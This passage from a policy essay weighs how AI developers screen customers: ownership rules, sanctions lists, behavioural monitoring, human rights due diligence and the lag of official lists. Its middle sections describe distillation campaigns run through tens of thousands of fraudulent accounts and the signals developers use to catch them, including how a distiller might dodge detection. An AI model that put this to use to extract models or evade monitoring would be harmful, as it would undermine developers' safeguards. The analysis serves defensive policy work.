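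The first step has a basis in law, because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. A subsidiary in Singapore also has to obey Singaporean law, and its managers might refuse an instruction from headquarters, but a majority owner can normally replace them. However, most governments, including the American one, can compel their own companies in some way, so the argument also depends on a judgment about which governments would use that power to do serious harm. Anthropic makes such a judgment when it calls China an adversarial nation.

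It is less clear what a government would gain from compelling a subsidiary to cooperate. An intelligence service couldn't get a hosted model's weights from a subsidiary that is only a customer, but it could demand the subsidiary's data, the model's answers it has saved, or the use of its account. The account is probably the most valuable, because the service could then send its own questions under the name of an ordinary business, such as a logistics company.

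Anthropic's announcement doesn't cite a case in which this has happened. Semafor cites Wall Street Journal reporting that a wide range of Chinese companies are helping China's army adopt advanced technology, including for underwater drones and combat decisions. That supports the worry about military use, but it doesn't show that the companies were forced to help or worked through foreign subsidiaries.

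Some harms are easier for the developer to detect than others. Distillation at scale takes many requests, which leave a pattern. The Next Web reported that in June 2026 OpenAI suspended API access for users linked to Alibaba after it spotted suspected distillation, and that it told the American government. OpenAI did this without an ownership rule, but it could act only after the suspicious requests had begun. Military work is harder to recognise, because an engineer fixing the software for an underwater sensor may ask the same questions whether the buyer is a navy or a fish farm. A secret order to hand over saved answers would not appear in the developer's records.

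So ownership is most useful as a proxy for the first two of Anthropic's reasons and least useful for distillation, where the developer has better evidence. A compliance team can also check ownership before the customer sends any requests. Many countries keep company registers, and an applicant can supply a list of shareholders. The registers can be wrong or out of date, and Chinese users have found ways round Anthropic's rule, but a large group's declared subsidiaries are easy to find. It is harder to decide how large an ownership stake should count.

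### Half of a half

The best-known ownership rule is the Treasury's 50 percent rule, which blocks companies at least half owned by blocked persons. A compliance officer applies it by going down the ownership chain one company at a time, adding up the shares in each company held by blocked persons and by companies already found to be blocked. If the total is 50 percent or more, that company is blocked too, and all the shares it holds in other companies count toward the totals at the next level.

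Suppose that X, a blocked company, owns 50 percent of B, and B owns 50 percent of C. The rule blocks B because X owns half of it. B's stake in C then counts as a blocked stake, so the rule blocks C as well. Yet X's economic share of C, meaning its claim on C's profits, is only a quarter:

0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25

If the chain had two more companies at the bottom, each half owned by the one above, X's economic share of the last company would fall to 6.25 percent, and the rule would still block that company. If X instead owned 49 percent of B and B owned all of C, X would have a 49 percent economic share of C, and the rule would block neither company.

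The rule also adds blocked owners' stakes together. If X and another blocked company, Y, each own 25 percent of D, then D is blocked even if X and Y have never dealt with each other. But a blocked owner with 49 percent of E does not trigger the rule, even if a shareholder agreement lets that owner choose most of E's board. The Treasury's guidance says the rule concerns ownership, not control. The Treasury advises caution with companies like E, which it may later list by name.

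If the concern is compulsion, it makes sense to ignore the economic share, because an owner can keep control through several layers of companies even as its share of the dividends shrinks. A parent with 51 percent of a company that has 51 percent of another can usually get its way in both, though its economic share of the second is about 26 percent. A 49 percent owner who picks the board can get its way too, so for this purpose the Treasury's rule is wrong to leave that company out.

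Anthropic's test starts from companies headquartered in unsupported places, whether or not any government has listed them. The table applies both tests to the same structures. In the Treasury's column, X and Y are blocked companies. In Anthropic's columns, they are Chinese companies that no government has listed, and all the other companies are Singaporean.

| Structure | Economic share of X and Y | Treasury's rule | Anthropic's "more than 50%" test | Anthropic's wider wording on control |
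|---|---|---|---|---|
| X owns 50% of B | 50% | Blocked | Not met | Depends on who can direct B |
| B, above, owns 50% of C | 25% | Blocked | Not met | Depends on who can direct B and C |
| X and Y each own 25% of D | 50% | Blocked | Not met | Depends on whether X and Y act together |
| X owns 49% of E and chooses most of its board | 49% | Not blocked | Not met | Probably barred |
| X owns 51% of F | 51% | Blocked | Met | Barred |
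| F, above, owns 51% of G | 26% | Blocked | Met if majority stakes carry down the chain; not met if shares are multiplied | Barred |

The first three rows depend on whether the threshold is "at least half" or "more than half". The difference matters in practice because two companies often split a joint venture equally. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how to calculate an indirect stake, so the last row is ambiguous under the percentage threshold alone. The wording on control settles that case, since X has a majority in F and F has a majority in G.

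European Union sanctions come closer to this wider wording. Under EU guidance, a company's assets can be treated as frozen if a listed person either owns or controls it. Signs of control include the power to appoint or remove most of the board, a majority of votes through an agreement with other shareholders, and dominant influence by other means. A European bank would therefore have to look closely at E, and would probably treat it as controlled unless E could show otherwise.

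A control test identifies whoever actually controls a company, but it depends on documents that outsiders rarely see, and two careful companies may read the same shareholder agreement differently. Nearly everyone who applies an ownership test reaches the same result, but an owner can avoid it by keeping its stake at 49 percent. Anthropic uses both tests, which makes evasion harder but leaves some honest applicants unable to tell whether they qualify. In 2025, the Commerce Department tried to extend the Entity List to subsidiaries using only a 50 percent ownership test, but it has since suspended that rule.

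Bukit Lane would probably pass both ownership tests. Its Hong Kong shareholder owns 30 percent, well below the threshold, and would fall under the broader test only if it could direct the company, perhaps because the other 70 percent is spread among staff. Neither test considers Bukit Lane's client, the interior ministry that wants to sort people's posts. An ownership rule would make the developer study the shareholder closely, even though the client is more worrying.

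### How many harmless customers are too many?

An ownership rule denies access to companies with Chinese owners even though most of them are not fronts for the army. Defenders of the rule can accept this and still think it worthwhile, because their case depends on how much harm would result from the rare front that is mistakenly cleared.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in every 200 Chinese-owned applicants would misuse a model, and that the developer's monitoring would prevent half of the resulting harm. Refusing all 200 would prevent the other half but wrongly turn away 199 applicants. This is worthwhile only if the misuse would, without monitoring, do at least 398 times as much damage as an average false refusal. Misuse could easily do that much damage if the model can help an attacker shut down a power grid, but not if it drafts emails to customers.

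This suggests that an ownership rule should depend on what the model can do. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues for something like this in The Next Web. He says Chinese firms should not have access to the most advanced models, wherever they log in. Anthropic's rule covers its services generally, so the games studio can't use a small, cheap model either.

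The calculation also depends on refusal stopping the misuse. An Anthropic executive admitted that some of the business would go to competitors, and the Singapore sales suggest where it could go. Chinese firms also have strong domestic models, and The Decoder argued in 2025 that the rule might have little effect in China until American developers could train on far more computing power than Chinese ones. If a refused customer switches to another model of similar quality, the refusal prevents little harm, though it also barely inconveniences the customer. The reply is that some developer has to adopt the rule first, but this would be more convincing if OpenAI or Google had followed in the ten months before the Singapore sales became public.

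### Origin

Some critics object to the principle as well as the numbers. An ownership rule refuses a company because of where its owner comes from, regardless of what the company has done. Anthropic answers this with its first reason. If the law can compel a company regardless of what its staff want, refusing the company doesn't accuse them of anything. That is a fair answer for companies. A company, unlike a person refused for their birthplace, can also change its status under the rule by finding a new majority owner.

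Anthropic's policy does not mention nationality. But in October 2026, several people said Anthropic had closed their accounts right after they uploaded Russian passports for an identity check, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). One, a paying subscriber, said he lived in New Zealand, a supported country, on a four-year visa. Others lived in Georgia and Armenia. The user in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic's security team cited "a large number of signals" without specifying them.

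These reports don't establish that the passports caused the suspensions. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) says Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality was the reason. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), some users with Chinese passports said they lost access, one of them after an earlier approval, while others said they could still use Claude. EconoTimes also says that logging in from an unsupported region can prompt an identity check. Someone who used Claude while visiting family in Moscow might therefore face both a check and a ban because of where they logged in, whatever their passport. Anthropic has published no totals, and people whose checks went smoothly have little reason to post about them.

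A developer that closed accounts because of passports could violate discrimination law. New Zealand's Human Rights Act treats nationality and citizenship as part of national origin and restricts discrimination by those who provide services to the public. The Unruh Civil Rights Act in California, where Anthropic is based, bars businesses from discriminating by national origin or citizenship. Such laws mainly protect people, so a test of corporate ownership is legally safer than a test of passports. The legal risk of the clause on employees abroad is somewhere between the two, since most employees of a Russian company are presumably Russian. A developer can say that the law requires it to refuse someone under sanctions, but it can't say that about a rule it chose to adopt.

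### GitHub in 2019

Technology companies have applied country rules before, and GitHub's experience shows how such a rule can spread beyond its intended target. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, stores software projects in public or private repositories. In July 2019 it cut off private repositories and paid accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with American sanctions. According to GeekWire, its chief executive, Nat Friedman, wrote that GitHub had tried hard to do "no more than what is required by the law" and that public repositories remained open to everyone.

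Some users described broader restrictions. One complained, in a post that Tech Monitor reproduced, that GitHub had also blocked the web pages of public projects. *U.S. Sanctions Impact on the Git Community* describes a developer, Saeedi, who said GitHub had blocked his free accounts, although its policy allowed certain free services in sanctioned countries. A developer in Crimea lost access immediately and couldn't back up his data, according to TechSpot's *GitHub confirms it has blocked developers in Iran, Syria, Cuba, North Korea*. His case may not be over-compliance, because GitHub understood the law to forbid such downloads. These are individual complaints, and nobody seems to have counted how many people GitHub blocked unnecessarily.

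Companies have a clear incentive to refuse more customers than the rules require, though. The government can punish a company for serving someone it should have refused, while a company that refuses a permitted customer usually loses only that customer's business. Friedman said that GitHub could not risk a finding that it had broken the sanctions. Anthropic faces no such penalty for breaking its own ownership rule, so it has more room to accept applicants whose eligibility is unclear.

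GitHub says it determines users' locations from sources including IP addresses and payment history, and does not flag anyone based on nationality or ethnicity. It also restricts organisations whose key people or members show "sufficient ties" to a sanctioned place. That phrase is about as hard to apply as Anthropic's wording on control. Users flagged by mistake can appeal by sending proof that they have no such ties, and people who travel to a sanctioned place can ask for their accounts back after they leave.

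GitHub later obtained the Treasury licence it needed to restore all its cloud services, free and paid, to developers in Iran. Anthropic could exempt harmless customers from its ownership rule without government permission, but its 2025 announcement includes no exemptions and no way to apply for one.

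## The case for relying on the company's own evidence

A developer could also give the Chinese-owned games studio an account and watch how it uses the model. Lists, red flags and share registers are only indirect evidence of how a customer uses the model, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers can often see this directly. The developer's **own evidence** is what it knows about a customer from the customer's use of the model, the customer's documents or outside reporting. On this view, that evidence should settle most cases the law leaves open.

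Supporters of relying on the company's own evidence disagree about what the company should look for. Some would judge customers by their conduct, so a game studio could use the model to write dialogue but would lose its account if it tried to copy the model, wherever its owners live. Others would ask who might get hurt, and would rely on human rights due diligence. The two approaches can lead to different decisions about the same customer. An interior ministry that pays its bills, uses one account and never tries to copy the model would pass a review of its conduct as a customer, but due diligence could still find that it harms the people it uses the model to identify.

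### Selling to Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent

OpenAI and Google were judging customers by their conduct when they sold to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, sales that became public in July 2026. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups* describes how the subsidiaries used the developers' models from places such as Singapore and Hong Kong, under the developers' terms of use. The article doesn't name the models, so it is hard to judge how risky the sales were.

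According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units* (2026), the sales were lawful because American export controls target particular entities and places, and leave Singapore largely unrestricted. A subsidiary incorporated there operates under Singaporean law and can sign contracts that its parent in China cannot. The US government was restricting a few of the newest models at the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but according to Il Sole 24 Ore it had no general ban on supplying AI software to Chinese companies.

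A Singapore office is not suspicious in itself. *US and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both opened applied AI labs there within a year, while Tencent and other Chinese firms increased their investment.

OpenAI's promise to enforce safeguards and watch for misuse is a better defence of the sales than Google's appeal to terms of service that forbid distillation, because a ban in a contract achieves little unless the seller can detect a breach. But outsiders have no good way to check how closely OpenAI watches for misuse.

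Supporters of this approach have one example. In June 2026, OpenAI suspended Alibaba-linked users over suspected distillation but left other Chinese-owned customers alone, as judging by conduct is supposed to work. However, OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups* notes that OpenAI disclosed the suspension after the Financial Times contacted it about the sales. It isn't clear how much material the users had collected by then.

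Anthropic's ownership rule already barred Alibaba, but it doesn't seem to have kept Alibaba out. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest known distillation campaign against it. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the alleged campaign involved about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and 28.8 million exchanges, and that Alibaba has not commented. If the accusation is right, the rule stopped Alibaba from signing up under its own name, but Anthropic still had to study the accounts' behaviour to detect Alibaba's use.

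A developer can watch a named account more easily than 25,000 false ones, which is a reason to admit such customers openly. It is not a decisive one, because a company that wants to copy a model may open an account in its own name for ordinary work and use false ones for the copying.

### What a developer can observe

The most detailed public account of this kind of monitoring is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of making more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, which one busy programmer could reach. Counting each account's requests separately would therefore have missed much of the activity, so Anthropic had to work out which accounts belonged together.

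DeepSeek's accounts sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods, apparently to spread the load and avoid detection. Internet addresses and request metadata, the technical details sent with each request, pointed to particular laboratories. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

The content of the requests also mattered, but only in bulk. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt telling the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any customer might write that, but it looks suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

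Each clue has an innocent explanation too, as the last column of the table suggests.

| Signal | What Anthropic reported | Who else might look like this |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | More than 13 million exchanges in MiniMax's campaign | A company summarising a large archive |
| Prompt patterns | Repetitive prompts, some asking the model to write out its reasoning step by step | A team testing whether the model is reliable enough for its product |
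| Linked accounts | Matching internet addresses, metadata and infrastructure | Colleagues on one office network |
| Payment | Methods shared between accounts | A university paying for its researchers |
| Timing | Synchronised traffic; MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours | Any customer with scheduled jobs and an interest in upgrading |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the leading developers, likewise says that every common method of extracting a model's reasoning also has benign uses, so detecting such attempts is a significant technical challenge.

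A rough calculation shows why one signal shouldn't be enough to close an account. Imagine a service with 100,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to distillers. Its detector catches 95 percent of the distillers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag 95 distillers and 999 innocent customers, so the chance that a flagged account belongs to a distiller is only about 9 percent:

95 ÷ (95 + 999) ≈ 0.087

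These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever misuse is rare. A flag gives the developer a reason to look for other kinds of evidence, such as a payment card shared with accounts already under suspicion. Anthropic says it combined several kinds before naming anyone. With MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans, and it caught the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

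Monitoring can reveal other kinds of misuse. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a group of accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write comments and draw cartoons against American technology policy. The users also asked for help designing systems to monitor social media. OpenAI banned them for what they did with the model and did not need to find their names on a government list.

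Users can reveal things to a chatbot that they wouldn't put on an application form. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes people behind inauthentic social media accounts who had ChatGPT edit their work reports, and the reports revealed how they thought about operational security.

Governments have also begun to distinguish between users by their conduct. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the Trump administration treats small-scale or authorised distillation as a normal part of AI development, but calls distillation theft when a company does it on an industrial scale through fraudulent accounts, evasive techniques or breaches of the developer's terms. The technique can be the same in both cases, so someone has to check how the customer got access and what it agreed to. The developer is usually best placed to know both.

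### What it can't observe

A developer sees a request and the model's answer, but not what the customer does with it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for videos, which it apparently meant to generate with other models. OpenAI could see only part of the work. If Bukit Lane's product summarises posts for the interior ministry, the developer might see every post and every summary without learning that the police arrested one of the writers.

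Resale hides more from the developer, because Bukit Lane could send all its clients' requests through a single account and the developer might not know which came from the ministry. Some resellers hide their customers on purpose. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

The developer sees the least of how a customer uses its model when the customer runs it privately. Some governments and companies want a model on their own machines, or on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet. The developer then can't study their requests or switch off the service if a newspaper later reports an abuse. It has to decide whether to grant access based on documents and promises, much as an exporter of machinery does.

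Even when a company hosts its model, it can observe a customer's conduct only after granting access. This delay matters far more when a single good answer could help someone break into a hospital's network than it does for distillation, where each exchange adds a little and stopping a campaign halfway prevents much of the loss. Monitoring is therefore a better substitute for other checks against slow, repetitive misuse than against quick, severe misuse.

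### Human rights due diligence

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, start with the people a product may affect. Under them, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights that goes beyond obeying national law and applies whether or not governments meet their own obligations. The principles are not a treaty, and courts don't enforce them directly. But a developer that accepts them can't give a ministry access just because it is absent from American lists.

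A company first adopts a public policy, approved by its most senior managers, that commits it to respecting human rights. It then identifies the harm its products and business relationships do or might do. Under the principles, it should consult the people who could suffer that harm or, where it can't reach them safely, credible people who understand their situation. For Bukit Lane's ministry project, the developer might talk to journalists and defence lawyers in the ministry's country, since the ministry is unlikely to tell the developer that it jails its critics.

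Companies can't deal with every risk at once, so under the principles, they should start with the most severe. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right. A wrongful arrest is grave and nobody can give back the months in prison, so the ministry project could deserve attention before a problem that affects far more customers, such as an inaccurate translation feature.

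What the company must do next depends on how it is connected to the harm. If it causes the harm, it should stop. If it contributes to the harm, it should stop contributing and use its influence to reduce the harm that remains. If its product is only linked to the harm through a business relationship, it should use its influence over the other party, try to gain more if it has too little, and consider ending the relationship if that fails.

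It isn't obvious which of these describes an AI developer. A developer that adapts a model to pick out government critics is surely contributing to their arrest. One that sells general access to Bukit Lane, an eleven-person software firm, may only be linked to the arrests. Even then, the developer has influence over the firm, because it can make the account conditional on dropping the ministry's project.

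The company should then track whether its response worked, using measurements as well as feedback from the people affected, and publish enough for outsiders to judge the response. If it caused or contributed to harm, it should also help provide a remedy, because closing the ministry's account might prevent another arrest but wouldn't help someone already in prison.

The principles also call for companies to comply with applicable law, so they don't permit a developer to serve a party under sanctions. But they allow the developer to consider whether a refusal does harm. A rule that refuses everyone in the ministry's country, for example, would also refuse the ministry's critics. The Global Network Initiative is a forum of technology companies, civil society groups, investors and academics. Its *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* lists restrictive export controls, overbroad censorship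 and discriminatory surveillance among the government measures that can damage rights.

### Standards for government customers

Due diligence relies heavily on judgment, and a sales team under pressure may want clearer rules. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, which a former member of Google DeepMind posted on the Alignment Forum in 2026, proposes two. The developer's AI would not help select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each engagement, and it would not turn bulk data into profiles of people who weren't already specific subjects of an investigation.

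These standards depend on how a government uses the model. They apply to any agency with coercive power over people, such as the power to watch, detain or use force, even if its government is friendly. That includes the FBI, American immigration officers and local police, as well as the armed forces, intelligence services and police of other countries.

The standards would apply to Bukit Lane's project if the ministry runs a police force, because they cover products that other firms build on the model when the developer knows who the end user is. The ministry could ask the model to summarize online complaints in aggregate, but not to search everyone's posts and list likely agitators. The same prohibition would apply to a police department in Ohio.

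The framework treats agencies more equally than it treats the people they investigate. An agency would need a judge's order before using the AI to individually analyse American citizens, permanent residents or anyone on American soil. Foreigners abroad would get less protection, though some protections apply to everyone. For example, no agency could begin an individual analysis solely because of someone's ethnicity, religion or political expression. The difference may reflect American law, but it fits awkwardly with a theory that rights belong to people everywhere.

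The framework also tries to remove the developer's largest blind spot by requiring any use that might breach the standards to run in the cloud, where the developer can monitor and suspend it. The developer would remove the general ability to target and profile people from any model used on an air-gapped system, and customers could use that model only for work outside both standards. This is sensible, but armies and intelligence agencies are the customers most likely to insist on private systems. The framework's author expected that the Pentagon "wouldn't want terms at all."

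A company might accept such limits out of self-interest. The framework cites a federal appeals court's 2026 decision to uphold a $42 million verdict against the defence contractor CACI over services it had provided under government direction. It acknowledges that no court has yet held an AI supplier liable on a comparable theory. Still, a supplier that has documented its checks could present those records in its defence if it were sued.

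### The company earns money by saying yes

A developer that gathers its own evidence also decides how hard to look, and it loses a sale if it refuses a customer. The framework was designed on the assumption that Google's cloud division "would push deals through any loophole".

The record on distillation doesn't answer this objection. OpenAI gave up some revenue when it cut off Alibaba's affiliates, but it also protected its own product from a rival, so enforcing its rules served its commercial interest. That is little evidence of whether the company would give up a profitable contract with a ministry that harms only its own citizens. The ban on the influence operation is somewhat better evidence, although OpenAI lost very little by closing a few ChatGPT accounts.

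One remedy is to take part of the decision away from the people who make the sale. The framework would set up a review body of seven senior staff, only two of them from the division that sells to governments. Members would not review their own deals. Reviews of sensitive contracts would take ten working days and could be extended once by another ten.

The body could not block a contract. If it found a breach and the chief executive went ahead anyway, the override would be counted in a yearly report to the company's AI staff. So the arrangement works only if the company's leaders don't want their staff to learn of overrides, which may be true at a company whose researchers can easily find other jobs. A company that follows government lists has the same conflict of interest, because it profits from every unlisted customer it decides not to investigate.

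### Companies can't tap telephones

No developer can match a government's intelligence on a weapons-buying network, but companies have sometimes acted first on misuse of the models themselves. Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of such misuse in February 2026, and OpenAI suspended Alibaba's affiliates in June. According to MeriTalk, American cyber agencies named all four companies, along with StepFun and Z.AI, in a joint advisory on 8 September.

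The advisory isn't fully independent confirmation, because the developers had already given the government some of their findings. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique.

Developers can also fill gaps in their knowledge by sharing what they find. Fudan University cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum in 2026. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September. Two developers finding the same pattern is stronger evidence than one finding it, provided the second didn't start from the first one's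 conclusion.

However, if developers share information about customers and the three largest all refuse one because a single developer suspects it, they have created a list of their own. Unlike the Entity List, this list has no published standard, no vote and no procedure for removal. It would be safer for developers to share the technical signs of misuse and for each to check its own records for them.

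### Somebody has to read the requests

Judging customers by their conduct requires monitoring them, including the honest ones. Anthropic says it traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. The same methods could identify a dissident who uses a false location to reach Claude, and a government may demand such records from the developer that holds them.

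This is particularly awkward for supporters of human rights due diligence, because privacy is one of the rights they want companies to respect. They can reply that country and ownership rules also intrude on privacy, since applicants have to hand over passports and shareholder registers before anyone suspects them of anything.

A developer can also limit how far monitoring intrudes on customers' privacy. Staff can learn a good deal from payment records, timing and linked accounts before reading any prompts, so they could read the content only when several of these signals look suspicious together. It makes sense to watch more closely where the model can do more damage, such as writing code that exploits security flaws, and to leave alone harmless uses such as drafting a wedding speech. Some conflict remains, because a customer with a legitimate need for secrecy, such as a law firm, may want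 a service that nobody monitors. The developer then needs another reason to trust that customer.

### No court of appeal

Alibaba has asked an American court to take it off the Section 1260H list, calling the Pentagon's decision "arbitrary and capricious". It has no similar way to contest OpenAI's suspension of its affiliates. It could perhaps argue breach of contract, but such contracts usually give the supplier wide discretion. Small customers are worse off because they might lose access and never learn why, for example if their innocent requests passed through the same reseller as a distiller's.

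The Guiding Principles partly address this by calling on companies to provide or join grievance procedures that are accessible, predictable, transparent and open to anyone the business harms. Both the customer who lost an account and the writer whom the ministry arrested could complain.

The framework for government contracts falls short of this. Its yearly count of overrides goes to employees, and it would keep the review body's deliberations under legal privilege. The company could then withhold them from someone suing it, but choose to show a court the parts that helped its case. This protects candid discussion inside the company but makes the evidence much less useful to outsiders.

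Explaining a decision in full teaches the guilty how to avoid detection. If a developer tells a distiller that it was caught through a shared payment card, the distiller will use separate cards next time. But the developer could tell the customer what kind of misuse it suspects, and let a reviewer who had no part in the decision see all the evidence. An honest customer can't answer a letter that cites only "a large number of signals", like the one the Claude user in Georgia received.

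## How far the lists lag behind events

OpenAI could suspend the accounts linked to Alibaba as soon as it suspected distillation. A government agency has to find out what a company did, gather evidence that meets a legal standard and usually persuade other agencies before it can list the company. A developer that relies on lists is therefore always working with old information.

Suppose the interior ministry that wants Bukit Lane's software starts arresting people for what they post online. It takes time for credible evidence of the arrests to become public outside the country, and more time for a government to list the ministry. This second delay, from the first credible public evidence to the listing, is the **lag**. There is a third delay before the new entry reaches the developer's screening software. All three delays can cause false clearances. If the ministry later stops the arrests,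 the government takes time to remove it from the list, and this fourth delay can cause false refusals.

### Where the time goes

The first delay depends partly on how well the abuser hides the abuse. Schiff (2026), a letter from Senator Adam Schiff and six other senators to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, describes how two Venezuelan intelligence services make arbitrary arrests and hide detainees' whereabouts from their families and lawyers. If a prisoner's lawyer can't find him, a foreign embassy will probably take even longer to do so. When someone misuses a model, the developer may know before anyone else, as Anthropic did with MiniMax's distillation campaign.

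Adding a new entry to the screening software should take very little time. Apple was screening against the Treasury's entry for SIS d.o.o. on the day of the listing, so a slow update did not cause its failure to match the name.

The second delay can grow the most. The committee that runs the Entity List normally votes within 30 days of receiving a proposal, so if a company joins the list three years after a newspaper exposed it, most of that time probably passed before any agency proposed adding it. Someone in government has to notice the evidence, find time to build a case, and want to bring it. Commerce added nobody to the list between October 2025 and the following July, so a company exposed in November 2025 was still unlisted about eight months later, however good the evidence against it.

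A publishing schedule can add to the wait. The last two editions of the Section 1260H list came out about 17 months apart. If the Pentagon adds companies only in new editions, and evidence emerges at a steady rate, the average wait is half that gap, or about eight and a half months, even if officials decide instantly. Under the yearly schedule that the law sets, the average would be six months.

### Some dated cases

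The table gives six intervals whose start and end dates are public. Only the first two concern the time from evidence to official action, and both measure it imperfectly.

| Case | Start | End | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delcy Rodríguez, Venezuelan official | March 2015: presidential order authorising sanctions over abuses in Venezuela | 2018: sanctioned under that order | About three years |
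| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | February 2026: Anthropic accuses them of distillation | 8 September 2026: American cyber agencies name them in an advisory, which is not a listing | More than six months |
| SIS d.o.o. | 24 February 2015: joins the SDN List | Same day: Apple screens against the new names, but misses the match | Less than a day |
| Xiaomi | 14 January 2021: Pentagon designation | 11 May 2021: Pentagon agrees to remove it | About four months |
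| Changji Esquel | July 2020: joins the Entity List | Still listed two years later | At least two years |
| Delcy Rodríguez | 2018: sanctioned | 1 April 2026: sanctions removed | More than seven years |

The dates in these cases are public because somebody sued, paid a penalty, published an accusation or wrote to a cabinet secretary. Most listings involve none of those things, so these cases can't show how long the typical lag is.

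Rodríguez's case also shows how much the measured delay depends on the starting date. The senators note that the State Department has documented abuses by the Venezuelan government since its report on 1999. Sanctions on Rodríguez came nearly two decades after that, and about three years after the 2015 order. The date that matters is when credible evidence emerged against Rodríguez personally, which is neither of these and is the hardest to establish. Someone can therefore make the government look slow or prompt by choosing between an early report about the country and a late one about the person.

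Even a complete set of listings would give too low an average, because it would leave out companies that the government never listed. Suppose journalists expose ten companies, and the government lists five of them after 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 months. The average for those five is 18 months. If the other five are still unlisted after five years, the average for all ten is already at least 39 months:

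(6 + 12 + 18 + 24 + 30 + 5 × 60) ÷ 10 = 39

Some of the five may never deserve to be listed, so a fair study would also have to judge the evidence against companies the government did not list.

### The calendar of the human rights reports

The State Department must send its human rights reports, the *Country Reports*, to Congress by 25 February each year. *State Department Sabotages Country Reports on Human Rights Practices* (2025), from CGRS, an asylum-law centre in San Francisco, says the department is supposed to put them online a few weeks later. In practice they often came out in March or April, and the edition covering 2023 came out on 22 April 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service.

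The edition covering 2024 came out on 12 August 2025. If the ministry made its first arrests at the beginning of January 2024, they were more than 19 months old by then. Abuses spread evenly over the year would have been a little over 13 months old on average, compared with about eight months if the department had published on 25 February.

The edition covering 2025 was due on 25 February 2026. It had still not appeared on 6 August, when the senators described the edition covering 2024 as the most recent available. A developer that consulted the latest *Country Reports* that day would have read about events that were 19 to 31 months old.

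American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, and Rodríguez took over. The senators pointed out that even the overdue edition would cover events only through the end of 2025, and asked Rubio to report separately on what had happened since. The first edition to cover Rodríguez's government isn't due until February 2027. By the senators' account, the old report would still have given a developer roughly the right warning, because the same security services were making arbitrary arrests and more than 300 political prisoners remained in detention, but the developer would have needed newer sources to know that.

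Some other organisations publish sooner. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026) came out on 4 February and covers events of 2025. Freedom House, an American group that scores countries on political rights and civil liberties, published *The Growing Shadow of Autocracy* (2026) in about March, and Amnesty International (2026) followed in April. The European Union is about as slow as the State Department was with its report on 2024. The web page for the *2025 EU Report on Human Rights and Democracy Annual Report* (2026) from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, is dated 11 August.

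| Publisher | Year covered | Publication | Age of an event on 1 January | Age of an event on 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | 2023 | 22 April 2024 | Almost 16 months | Almost 4 months |
| State Department | 2024 | 12 August 2025 | 19 months | 7 months |
| State Department | 2025 | Not out by 6 August 2026 | More than 19 months | More than 7 months |
| Human Rights Watch | 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 13 months | 1 month |
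| Freedom House | 2025 | About March 2026 | 14 to 15 months | 2 to 3 months |
| Amnesty International | 2025 | April 2026 | 15 to 16 months | 3 to 4 months |
| EEAS | 2025 | By 11 August 2026 | Up to 19 months | Up to 7 months |

A missing year can matter a lot. Freedom House found that political rights and civil liberties deteriorated in 54 countries during 2025 and improved in 35. Tanzania had one of the largest falls and Syria one of the largest gains, so a developer relying on information about 2024 might trust a Tanzanian agency too much and a Syrian one too little. Freedom House also scores each country out of 100, so a compliance team could have software flag any country whose score drops sharply, and then read about that country's police and ministries. A drop in the score would be a poor basis for deciding on a customer, but it could reasonably be used to choose which files to reopen.

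The non-governmental reports have gaps too. Amnesty International warns that a country's absence from its report doesn't mean nothing of concern happened there. Annual reports also go out of date between editions, so even Human Rights Watch's will be more than a year behind events by early 2027. For assessing a particular ministry, recent news coverage and local human rights groups are likely to be more useful than any of these reports.

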